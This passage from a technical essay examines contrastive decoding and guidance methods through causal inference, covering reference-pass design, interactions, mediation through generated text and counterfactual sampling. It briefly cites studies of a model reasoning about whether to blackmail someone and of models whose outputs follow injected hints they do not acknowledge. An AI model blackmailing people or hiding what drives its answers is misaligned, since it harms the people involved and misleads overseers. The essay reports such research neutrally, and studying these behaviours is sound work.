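Lee and colleagues turned these measurements into a decoding rule, factorized contrastive decoding. It runs three passes and adds two contrasts to the main one:

$$s=\ell+\gamma_D(\ell-\ell_D)+\gamma_E(\ell-\ell_E)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of a token under the full prompt, $\ell_D$ under the opposite directive, and $\ell_E$ with the other passage. The strengths $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_E$ control the two contrasts separately. The researchers chose 1.0 for the directive and 0.5 for the passage on development questions separate from the test, and used these values for all models. The directive's strength is higher because its contrast acts mainly where there is a conflict, while the passage's contrast acts everywhere.

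Suppose the margin of "three" over "two" in the World Cup example is −1.5 with the opposite directive. The contrast is then 1.0 for the directive and 1.5 for the passage. The rule gives a margin of $-0.5+1.0\times1.0+0.5\times1.5=1.25$, so "three" scores higher than "two".

The test used five sets of questions, two with passages that contradict what the models had learned and three with ordinary passages. The scores below are averaged over the six models and measure word overlap with the correct answer or, for one multiple-choice set, accuracy.

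| Method and strength | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Question alone, 1.0 (context-aware decoding) | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Other passage, 1.0 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Opposite directive, 2.0 | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Both replaced in one reference pass, 1.0 | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| Two contrasts, both at 1.0 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Two contrasts, 1.0 and 0.5 | 67.4 | 75.5 |

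The full method gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on contradicting passages but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. Among the questions that sampling had answered correctly with ordinary passages, context-aware decoding got 7.1% wrong and the full method got 3.7% wrong. In one of context-aware decoding's errors, the passage named the actress Rashida Jones along with her character, and Llama-3.1-8B answered with the character.

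The separate strengths thus mainly protect answers that were already right. Averaging the contrast over two other passages, which also takes three forward passes, gave almost the same result as using one passage, so the gain does not come simply from the extra computation. The gain on contradicting passages ranged from 1.7 points for the smallest model to 10.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the smallest model did slightly worse on ordinary passages than it did without any contrast. The method also takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling, and the tests covered only short answers.

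A further experiment compares deletion with replacement on MemoTrap, where the model has to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word. Deleting the instruction from the reference pass, which removes the whole task, raised accuracy from 66.0% to 69.1%. Keeping the instruction but replacing only the requested word with another example's ending raised accuracy to 72.0%.

### Designing a reference pass

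These results suggest starting with the comparison that the contrast is meant to make and changing only the part of the input that it concerns. To measure what a passage contributes, the reference should keep the instruction, the question and the layout, and contain another real passage of similar length and style. To measure what an instruction contributes, the passage should stay. It also helps to try several replacements. If another irrelevant passage gives a very different contrast, part of the effect belongs to the replacement. With $K$ replacements, the average contrast is

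$$Y(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Y(r_k)$$

This estimates the effect of the user's passage compared with a typical one. The price is $K$ reference passes for every token.

Realistic replacements still change many things at once, as the rewritten sentence about a leader did. *Text-Transport* (2023), which studies how texts affect their readers, describes the same problem with optimism, which usually occurs alongside positive emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of a single attribute as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text, and warns that an estimate is valid only if it represents the rest of the text well. One reference passage can't cover those variations. It differs from the user's passage in topic, names and style as well as in the answer, and the contrast includes all of these differences.

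A smaller edit would help. The original and altered passages of Lee and colleagues differ only in the answer, so subtracting the model's outputs for one from its outputs for the other would come close to isolating the answer's effect. But to make such an edit, a decoder would have to find the answer in the passage and replace it, and if it could do that, it would have little need for the contrast.

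Even this kind of edit has no neutral version, because a sentence about who plays Captain Phasma has to name somebody. If the reference passage names Gwendoline Christie, the contrast combines the push towards Paige O'Hara in one pass with the push towards Christie in the other. A third name would bring in its own associations, and a blank would produce a kind of sentence that is rare in the model's training data.

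## Logits, interactions and the strength of the contrast

A drug that cuts one patient's risk from 2% to 1% and another's from 40% to 20% halves both risks, but it lowers the first by 1 percentage point and the second by 20. The size of an effect depends on the scale used to measure it, and contrastive decoding has the same problem once the two passes are chosen.

### One effect on three scales

Suppose a model has to name the fruit in a photograph, and the reference pass leaves the photograph out. The numbers are invented, and the model considers only three answers.

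| Answer | Probability without photograph | Probability with photograph | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.41 | −1.59 |
| "apple" | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.24 | −0.52 | −2.52 |
| "quince" | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 | +1.61 | −0.39 |

"Banana" gains the most probability, but "quince" gains the most log-probability because it becomes five times as likely, while "banana" becomes one and a half times as likely. The last column ranks the answers in the same order as the log-probabilities, but all its values are negative, even though two of the three answers become more likely.

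The last two columns differ by a constant. Write $Z$ for the denominator of the softmax function in each pass. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{main}}(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}=(m_w-r_w)-\log\frac{Z_{\text{main}}}{Z_{\text{ref}}}$$

The last term is −2 in the example and is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens. The photograph changes the margin of "banana" over "quince" by −1.20 in both columns. The constant doesn't cancel in a single token's logit contrast, which therefore has no fixed zero. Bendre and colleagues count an object word as amplified when its logit contrast is positive, so their count depends partly on the constant. The constant doesn't affect their measurements of the margin between "Yes" and "No".

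The size of an effect can also depend on whether it is measured as a change in margin or in probability. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 increases the leading answer's probability from 50% to 73%, but raising the margin from 4 to 5 increases that probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The causal definitions allow any of these scales, since the outcome $Y$ can be any function of the model's output. The margin suits contrastive decoding because the formula adds and subtracts on that scale.

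Some methods use probabilities instead. *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) writes its optional contrast as $\lambda p_{\text{main}}-(\lambda-1)p_{\text{ref}}$, where $\lambda$ corresponds to $1+\alpha$. On this scale "quince" cannot overtake "banana", because "banana" gains more probability. The results still add up to 1, but they may not be probabilities, because some can be negative. At $\lambda=3$, "apple" gets $3\times0.35-2\times0.59=-0.13$.

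### Pointwise mutual information

When the treatment is a passage $c$ and the question is $x$, the difference in log-probability is a familiar quantity from information theory. Shi and colleagues identify it as the pointwise mutual information between the passage and the next token:

$$\text{PMI}(w;c\mid x)=\log\frac{p(w\mid c,x)}{p(w\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid w,x)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. The value is positive if the passage and the token make each other more likely. If the passage and the next token are independent given the question, the value is zero for every token and the contrast has no effect at any strength. Li and colleagues point out that contrasting a model with itself on a shortened context gives an objective already used in dialogue systems, which is to maximise the mutual information between the prompt and the reply.

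The pure difference gives easy tokens low scores even when the main pass strongly supports them. No probability exceeds 1, so a token's mutual information can be at most $-\log p_{\text{ref}}(w)$. The second half of "unicorn", with a reference probability of 0.99, can score at most 0.01, while "NetMessage", to which the small model assigned almost no probability, can score up to about 30.

Strictly speaking, the two probabilities must also come from one joint distribution, which requires the reference probability to equal the main pass's average probability over all the passages that might accompany the question. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about image generators, where the ratio of two models' distributions yields a true class probability only for a "Bayes-consistent pair". Language models need not meet this condition. If a model gives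 "three" a probability of 10% without a passage but 30% on average with one, then even a passage that gives it exactly 30% gets a score of $\log 3\approx1.1$. Two models of different sizes, or a clean image and a noised one, are even less likely to form such a pair. The causal reading doesn't need this condition, because the difference is the total effect of the treatment on the log-probability whether or not the two passes are consistent.

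### When subtraction isolates the evidence

The usual argument for contrastive decoding is that subtracting the reference pass cancels the language prior and leaves the visual evidence. This is exactly right under an additive model. Let $b$ be the margin that the wording produces and $e$ the margin that the evidence adds:

$$Y_1=b+e,\qquad Y_0=b,\qquad Y_1-Y_0=e$$

If the two sources interact, the main pass gives $b+e+i$ and the contrast is $e+i$. Two passes give only the sum $e+i$, so they cannot show how much of it is the interaction $i$.

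Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the wording and the evidence each raise a margin from 0 to 2 on their own, and together raise it to 4. The effects add, so there is no interaction on the margin. In probabilities, each source alone raises 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 points, but together they reach only 98%, a gain of 48 points rather than the 76 that the separate gains add up to. Scale may therefore partly explain why, in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the joint effect of replacing the passage and the directive was only 0.77 times the sum of the separate effects on one measure but nearly equal to the sum on another.

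Even if the additive model holds, it doesn't explain why anyone should add the contrast to the main pass. The main pass already contains $b+e$. For a model that weighs its evidence correctly, this is Bayes' rule in log-odds, with $b$ as the prior and $e$ as the evidence, and adding $\alpha e$ counts the same evidence again. The extra term helps if the model gives the evidence too little weight. Suppose the main pass is $b+ke$ with $k$ below 1. The contrast is then $ke$, and decoding gives

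$$b+(1+\alpha)\,k\,e$$

This equals $b+e$ when $\alpha=1/k-1$. A model that gives evidence half its proper weight needs a strength of 1, and a model that gives it four fifths needs 0.25. A single strength can be right everywhere only if the model underweights its evidence by the same factor everywhere.

The settings that researchers choose suggest that no single strength is best for every case. Shi and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the passage contradicts the model's memory. A strength of 0.5 helped on all their tasks, but higher values brought further gains only on tasks with such a conflict. *AdaCAD* (2024) adjusts the strength at every token using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two passes' distributions are and is at most 1. The intervention is therefore stronger where the passes disagree more, and close to zero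 where they agree.

### The yellow banana

The additive model fails when the evidence replaces the prior instead of adding to it. Suppose the photograph shows an ordinary yellow banana. The language model predicts "yellow" from the wording alone, but with the photograph it can read the colour from the image without relying on that prediction. The table gives invented margins of "yellow" over "green".

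| Margin of "yellow" over "green" | No photograph | Photograph of a yellow banana |
|---|---|---|
| "What color is this?" | 0 | +1.5 |
| "What color is the banana?" | +2 | +1.5 |

If the sources were additive, the photograph and the word "banana" would together give a margin of 3.5. The actual margin is 1.5, so the interaction is −2. The photograph raises the margin for "yellow" when the question doesn't name the fruit, but lowers it by 0.5 when the question includes "banana".

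The contrast for the second question is therefore −0.5, and ranking answers by the contrast alone picks "green". The contrast correctly estimates the causal effect, since the photograph lowered the model's probability for "yellow" from 88% to 82%. The mistake is to use that effect to judge what the photograph shows.

Contrastive decoding protects the answer for a while, because it starts from the main pass. The margin is

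$$1.5-0.5\,\alpha$$

At a strength of 1, "yellow" still has a probability of 73%. At 3, "yellow" and "green" are equally likely, and above 3 "green" is more likely, even though the banana is yellow.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, derive this turning point in general. They write contrastive decoding as $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\tau}\,p_{\text{main}}^{\,\tau}$, where $\tau=1+\alpha$. At $\tau=0$ this is the reference pass and at $\tau=1$ the main pass. Values in between interpolate, and larger ones extrapolate. The preference between two tokens reverses at

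$$\tau^{*}=-\frac{Y_0}{Y_1-Y_0}$$

For the banana this is $-2/(-0.5)=4$, which again gives $\alpha=3$. When both passes favour the right answer, interpolation cannot reverse it, because the margin stays between the two, but extrapolation can. Extrapolation also doesn't help when a false passage has already overridden a correct memory in the main pass, since a higher strength only widens the false answer's lead. The same formula applies to the end-of-text token, so a large strength can make an answer stop too early or run on.

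Jiang and colleagues propose a method that extrapolates only if the main pass's most likely token has a higher probability than the reference pass's. If "yellow" and "green" were the only candidates, these probabilities would be 82% and 88%, so the method would interpolate and keep "yellow". *AdaCAD* would also keep "yellow", since the divergence between the two distributions is below 0.01. On questions where the model's memory was right and the passage wrong, Jiang and colleagues' method raised exact-match scores from below 6 to between 16 and 33 across four model families, but it still fails on most of these questions. It chooses whether to extrapolate or interpolate based on the model's confidence, which a false passage can increase.

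### A treatment stronger than any that was run

The banana's contrast of −0.5 compares two passes that both took place. The decoding score at strength 3 describes neither of them. To see what it does describe, suppose that the treatment had a dose $d$, and that the margin followed a straight line through the two observed points:

$$Y(d)=Y_0+d\,(Y_1-Y_0)$$

Substituting $d=1+\alpha$ gives $Y_1+\alpha(Y_1-Y_0)$, which is the formula for contrastive decoding. A strength of 1 therefore predicts the margin at twice the dose.

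One cup of coffee reduced Maria's sleep by 90 minutes. If the effect were linear, she would lose three hours with two cups and six hours with four. Two evenings, one with coffee and one without, are too little evidence for that forecast, and mediation analysis doesn't justify it either. Its definitions combine treatment and mediator values that the researcher specifies, but don't describe how the outcome behaves at other doses. For a photograph, it isn't even clear what a double dose would be. Putting the same picture into the prompt twice is a different treatment, and its effect would have to be measured separately.

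Chang and colleagues give the line a different meaning for two models of different sizes, where it points towards a larger model. For two prompts, the main justifications come from optimisation. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for $\alpha\ge0$, the decoding distribution is the one that minimises

$$D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{main}})-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The chosen distribution $q$ stays close to the main pass but earns a reward for being far from the reference pass. At a strength of 1, distance from the reference counts half as much as closeness to the main pass. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, derives a broader identity for products of powers of distributions, which includes the pure difference as the case with exponents 1 and −1. These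 results characterise the formula exactly, but they hold just as well if the passage is false or the contrast points to the wrong colour.

The choice of strength therefore has to be justified by accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that raising the strength improved some methods for images and made others worse, and they attribute much of the difference to whether a method's contrast favours the true object.

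### What guidance samples from

Image generators use nearly the same arithmetic, called classifier-free guidance. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through many small denoising steps. At each step it makes one prediction with the text prompt and one without, then extrapolates from the prediction without the prompt past the one with it. Shi and colleagues point out the resemblance to their own method. The guidance scale, $\gamma$, equals $1+\alpha$.

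*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that guidance does not, in general, sample from $p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$, where $x$ is the picture and $c$ the prompt. Guidance combines $p(x\mid c)$ and $p(x)$ separately at every noise level, and adding noise to the combined distribution doesn't give the same result as combining the two after adding noise to each. The usual explanation is that guidance does sample from this distribution, which makes pictures that fit the prompt more common. It relies on Bayes' rule, by which the ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$ works as a classifier of how well a picture fits the prompt.

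In the paper's worked example, the data are normally distributed and have a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for three settings and two standard samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh randomness at each step, and DDIM, which does not.

| Variance of the samples | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution that guidance is supposed to give | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
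| DDPM with guidance | 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| DDIM with guidance | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Without guidance the samplers agree. With it, they produce different distributions, both narrower than the intended one.

Guidance can also push samples outside the range of the data. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve an example in which the prompted data form two clusters, at −3 and 3, and the unprompted model has a single broad distribution centred at 0. At $\gamma=3$, the clusters move to just inside −9 and 9, where the prompted distribution has almost no probability. This is consistent with how strong guidance exaggerates a subject's typical features. The samples also move closer to the picture the model would produce from zero noise, which reduces variety, though only up to a limit.

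A language model that picks one token has no noise levels, so its distribution is exactly the product of powers. The difficulty returns with longer text because the software normalises the scores again at every token. In an invented example, both passes give the first tokens A and B a probability of 50% each. After A, the passes agree. After B, the main pass gives two continuations 90% and 10%, while the reference pass gives them 50% each. At $\gamma=2$, B's weight relative to A's in the product of powers for whole texts is $0.9^2/0.5+0.1^2/0.5=1.64$, so that distribution would start with B 62% of the time ($1.64/2.64=0.62$). Token-by-token decoding starts with B 50% of the time. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for models that fill in masked tokens. In its example, the samples deviated from the intended distribution at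 every positive strength, though only slightly at low ones.

The closest parallel to contrastive decoding is in image generators that produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, tested three such models, always taking the highest-scoring token. The prompted pass alone produced pictures of nearly one colour, because both passes favoured repeating the previous token. The difference between the passes alone produced excessively complicated textures. Combining the two at an ordinary finite strength gave better pictures than either. In these models the contrast is useful as a correction to the main pass but makes a poor picture by itself, much as the contrast alone gives the wrong colour for the banana.

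### The plausibility constraint as a selection rule

In logits, the plausibility constraint is a fixed distance from the top, as O'Brien and Lewis show:

$$m_w\ge\max_v m_v+\log\beta$$

At the usual threshold of 0.1, a token is kept only if its logit is within 2.3 of the top token's. The rule does not use the reference pass, so it does not account for the treatment's effect. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, list the same rule among ordinary sampling methods, under the name min-p. They note that such rules condition a distribution on the tokens they keep. This leaves the margins between kept tokens unchanged and gives every other token a probability of zero.

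This step has no counterpart in the definition of a total effect. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the constraint to guidance for language models and acknowledges that it "departs from the probabilistic interpretation", but reports that it works well.

The constraint can hide a contrast that points the wrong way. Suppose the correct answer is "yellow", and its margin over "green" is 4 from the wording alone and 3 with the photograph. The contrast is −1, which favours "green", so without the constraint the answer would change once the strength exceeded 3. But "green" trails by 3 in the main pass, more than the 2.3 that the constraint allows, so it is removed and the model outputs "yellow" at any strength. A benchmark would score the answer as correct and would not reveal the faulty contrast.

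Useful contrasts can disappear in the same way. If the main pass wrongly gives "yellow" a logit 2.5 higher than "black", no contrast in favour of "black", however large, can correct the error. This may be common in yes-or-no tests. Bendre and colleagues report a median margin of 3.16 between the model's answer and the alternative for LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that margin the losing answer has about 4% of the winner's probability, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude it before the subtraction.

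The constraint does not prevent errors among plausible answers. In the original banana example, "green" is 22% as probable as "yellow" in the main pass and passes the constraint, so a contrast strength above 3 still produces the wrong colour. Chang and colleagues note that a threshold strict enough to remove all such answers would leave little variety in the text.

The constraint can also mislead researchers who study the contrast. If a treatment only adds random fluctuations to the scores, the tokens that pass the constraint are disproportionately those whose fluctuation in the main pass was upward. Their average contrast would therefore tend to be higher than that of the excluded tokens, even though the treatment carries no information. Chen and colleagues avoid this by reading the logits of their five candidate answers before any filtering. When the software samples at random, the constraint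 alone can improve the output, so a better score for the complete method doesn't show that the contrast helped.

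## Effects that run through the text already generated

In an answer longer than one token, an image can affect a later word directly, or indirectly by changing an earlier word that influences it. The words already written are therefore a mediator, and *See or Guess* treated the opening words of a caption as one.

### The same words in both passes

In standard contrastive decoding, the software picks a token from the combined scores and appends it to the text in both passes, so both always read the same words. If $m$ is the text so far, the contrast at the next step is

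$$CDE(m)=Y_{1,m}-Y_{0,m}$$

This is a controlled direct effect, with the text held fixed just as the doctor in Pearl's example fixes the dose of aspirin. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) finds the idea in a 1986 paper on treatments given in sequence, where the question is whether the first treatment still has an effect if everyone receives the second.

A natural direct effect would instead hold the text at $M_0$, the words the model would have written without the photograph. The text in contrastive decoding is generally neither $M_0$ nor $M_1$, because the contrast affects which words are chosen. The total effect on a whole answer, $Y_{1,M_1}-Y_{0,M_0}$, differs from both because it uses the text the model would have written under each condition.

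Suppose a model has to name the bridge in a photograph and considers only "Golden Gate" and "Brooklyn Bridge". The numbers are invented.

| | First word is "Golden" | "Gate" follows "Golden" | Whole answer is "Golden Gate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the photograph | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| Without it | 20% | 99% | 20% |

At the second step, both passes include "Golden" in their context and give "Gate" a probability of 99%, so the contrast is zero. Yet the photograph raised the chance of ending up with "Gate" from 20% to 89%, entirely through its effect on the first word.

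The contrasts do add up in one sense. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log\frac{p_1(w_1,\dots,w_T)}{p_0(w_1,\dots,w_T)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_1(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{p_0(w_t\mid w_{<t})}$$

For "Golden Gate", the step-by-step contrasts add up to $1.50+0=1.50$. This sum is the photograph's full effect on the log-probability of this particular text, but it doesn't cover what the model would have written instead.

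A small contrast late in an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the picture. If the text already says that the banana is black, the reference pass can get the colour from that text, even though it never received the picture. Errors spread in the same way. Once a description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, both passes may predict a leash, and the contrast then does little to correct the error.

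### How much of an effect the text carries

Experiments on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, show that this text can carry a substantial part of an effect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and studied reasoning that did not mention the hint. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning the model had written without it. They measured the natural indirect effect by removing the hint and supplying the reasoning the model had written with it.

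With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Which effect was larger depended on the model and on the form of the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the prompt's metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. But the model that searched the reasoning for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

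In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model had written under a misleading hint and copied it into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. Across 40 problems, the share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. So a treatment can have a large effect on the final answer through many small changes in wording, even if no single change stands out.

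Holding the text fixed can also mean that a model reads text it would not have written. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, or sentences from other contexts, into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone, its decisions changed little, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point changed them far more. Text from outside the model can still have large effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), plausible hints injected into the reasoning of three models made a target answer less likely to appear in the final list, by a median of 58 to 95 percentage points. The reference pass in contrastive decoding reads text it did not generate at almost every step, and these results give no general rule for how it will respond.

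### What a model would say and what it would have said

When Maria asks what would have happened without the coffee, she may be asking about an intervention, which is how she tends to sleep without it. Or she may be asking about a counterfactual, which is how she would have slept that particular evening, with the same worries and the same noisy neighbours. For a language model, the distinction matters only when the software samples tokens at random, because a second run can then differ from the first by chance alone.

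Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues illustrate this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) with a model whose answer gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh randomness, the new text may thank the user for asking. To find out what the model would have generated on this occasion, they have to reuse the original randomness. In the paper's example, the continuation then describes purple as the colour of lavender.

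The usual way to arrange this is the Gumbel-max construction. The software adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest sum:

$$w=\arg\max_v\,(z_v+g_v),\qquad g_v=-\log(-\log u_v)$$

Each $u_v$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Tokens drawn this way have exactly the softmax probabilities, but all the randomness is in the numbers $g_v$, which the software can store and reuse with different logits.

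Suppose, in an invented example with two possible answers, that "black" has a probability of 60% with the photograph of the banana and 20% without it, and that the sampler drew "black" with the photograph. A fresh run without the photograph gives "black" 20% of the time. If we remove the photograph but keep the same noise, the probability is higher, because the first draw rules out the noise values least favourable to "black". The noise values that give "black" without the photograph make up 20% of all cases, and all of them also give "black" with it. The probability is therefore $0.2/0.6$, or one third. The probability that the photograph made the difference on this occasion is two thirds, although in general it raises the chance of "black" by only 40 percentage points.

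If removing the photograph had made "black" more likely, the same noise would always have produced "black" again. With more than two tokens, another token can replace the original only if its probability increases relative to the original's. This property is called counterfactual stability.

Two texts generated with shared noise can still diverge. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a story from Lyra to Maeve, the new version matched the original for another sentence, then drifted towards a happy ending the original lacked. They also used shared noise to separate the direct and total effects of sex on income in invented census records, in which a model wrote each person's sex before their marital status, occupation and income. After changing the sex, they either kept the entries in between, which gives the direct effect, or let the model rewrite them, which gives the total effect.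 In Llama 3 8B, changing a man to a woman usually left the income unchanged or lowered it in both cases, and the total effect varied more. The original men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would have missed this.

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) extended the method to texts whose sampling noise was not stored. For each token in the text, their algorithm draws random numbers under which the original model would have chosen that token. It then runs an altered model with those numbers. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and generated the edited model's versions of 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences named Rome. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's supposed founder became a pope and the date moved from 1308 to 1108.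 Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations in the model. The second explanation fits an effect that runs through the text, since a pope is a more likely founder once the sentence says "Rome".

### Whether the noise belongs in the model

Many samplers give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. A construction in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) shows how much the counterfactuals can differ. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time, with or without a photograph. Its sampler might toss a coin that decides the answer regardless of the photograph. Or the coin might decide between two rules, "yes only with a photograph" and "yes only without one". No number of ordinary runs can distinguish the two samplers. But if the model has just said "yes" to a photograph, the same coin toss without the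 photograph would certainly have given "yes" under the first sampler and "no" under the second.

The defence of Gumbel-max is partly mathematical. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. They acknowledge that other samplers, including other stable ones, are possible.

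Beckers would leave the noise out and represent each token as truly random, with a probability that depends on all the text before it. The generated text then shows how the draws turned out after the actual prompt, but gives no information about draws after a different prompt. Every generated token depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes the conditions for all of them. Beckers proves that the counterfactual distribution is therefore the model's ordinary output distribution for the new prompt, so one can sample from it by running the model again on that prompt.

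On this view, Gumbel-max adds a preference for answers close to the original. That preference can be useful, for example when comparing models with fewer samples, but it makes it harder to find a small change to a prompt that would have changed the answer. Gumbel-max also has effects beyond stability. In one of his examples, two answers have probabilities of 40% and 60% under a new prompt. Stability doesn't rule out either answer, but Gumbel-max still changes the probabilities to 35% and 65%.

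Beckers's argument is persuasive for a model whose sampler is unknown, because the probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened on one occasion. If a program used Gumbel noise and stored it, rerunning the program with that noise answers a definite question about the program, though perhaps not about the language model. The theorem also covers only changed prompts, and Beckers leaves changes to the model itself, such as the edit about the Louvre, to later work.

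For average effects the choice doesn't matter, since

$$E[Y_1-Y_0]=E[Y_1]-E[Y_0]$$

however the randomness of the two runs is linked. A claim that a photograph usually changes an answer needs only ordinary reruns. A claim that it caused this particular answer needs an assumption about the sampler as well.

### Pinning an agent's later actions

The same problem arises on a larger scale in agents, systems in which a language model acts in a series of steps, such as searching a database and then calling a tool. Each action mediates the effects of earlier ones. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by changing one action and rerunning everything after it with fresh randomness. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) adds two comparisons. One reruns the later steps with their original randomness, and the other measures the changed action's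 direct effect by keeping every later action as it was in the original run.

Mahale's test case is small enough to check by hand. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are coin tosses with values 0 or 1. Step 4, a tool call, copies step 2, a search result, with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is

$$y=0.5\,a_2+0.5\,a_4$$

so steps 1 and 3 have no influence. In the original run the search result and the tool call are both 1, so $y=1$. The table shows how far the expected outcome moves when one step is drawn again.

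| Step drawn again | Later steps rerun, fresh noise | Later steps rerun, original noise | Later actions pinned | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (search result) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When the search result is drawn again, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With the original noise, the tool call copies the search result, so the outcome falls from 1 to an average of 0.5. If the tool call is held at 1, the outcome falls only to an average of 0.75. The difference between the two drops, 0.25, is the mediated effect, which is the total indirect effect for this run.

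Rerunning everything after step 1 with fresh noise also draws the search result again, so step 1 looks exactly as important as the search result. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly not zero. In 60 simulated runs, this rule always chose the tool call, whereas the search result had the largest effect under the original noise in 52 of them. Mahale thinks both answers are defensible, because one identifies where the outcome became fixed and the other identifies which action made the difference.

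The original noise can also be misleading. In the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the search result, one of the two is always 1 and the other 0, so $y$ is 0.5 regardless of the search result. The total effect of the search result is therefore zero, although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. The mediated effect also can't always be read as a share of the total. In a variant where the two routes have opposite effects, the total effect is 0.30, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is 0.40, or 133% of the total.

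Mahale tested these estimates only on artificial systems and has not run the planned experiment on a real one, where keeping the noise the same would be harder. Even without random sampling, a server's load can change its numerical results slightly. The paper cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, although the model always took the most likely token.

Pinned actions can also be implausible. If the new search result is 0, the tool call would be 1 only one time in ten, yet the direct effect is calculated with it held at 1. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how likely the pinned actions are after the change. Contrastive decoding could report the same figure without extra computation, because the reference pass already assigns a probability to every word it is given. In the bridge example, the reference pass gives "Golden" a probability of 20%, so the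 zero contrast for "Gate" describes a text that the model would seldom have begun without the photograph.

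## Contrasts between two models or two layers

The second pass can also run a different model on the same prompt and text so far. This is like comparing Maria's bedtime with her younger sister's on an evening when only Maria had coffee. We can measure the gap in minutes, but the sisters also differ in age, work and temperament, so the coffee may account for little of it.

Replacing one model with another still has a total effect on the scores for a given prompt, but the effect of size is harder to isolate. A model with 13 billion parameters starts training from different random weights than one with 125 million, so it is not just the smaller model with parameters added. To estimate the effect of size, researchers would have to train several models of each size on the same data and compare the averages, whereas contrastive decoding uses one model of each size.

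### Two models of different sizes

Li and colleagues tried different pairs of GPT-2 models and got the best text with the largest as the main pass and the smallest as the reference. Swapping the roles made the text worse. But a weaker reference wasn't always better. With a trigram model as the reference, which predicts each word from the two before it, the text scored 0.73 on a measure of similarity to human writing, compared with over 0.9 for the smallest GPT-2.

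The two passes differed in more than model size. The reference model received only the last token of the prompt, and for GPT-2 it also ran at a lower temperature of 0.5, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The shortened prompt seems to have mattered little. Judges preferred the original version for coherence 42% of the time, and a version that gave the reference model the full prompt 40% of the time.

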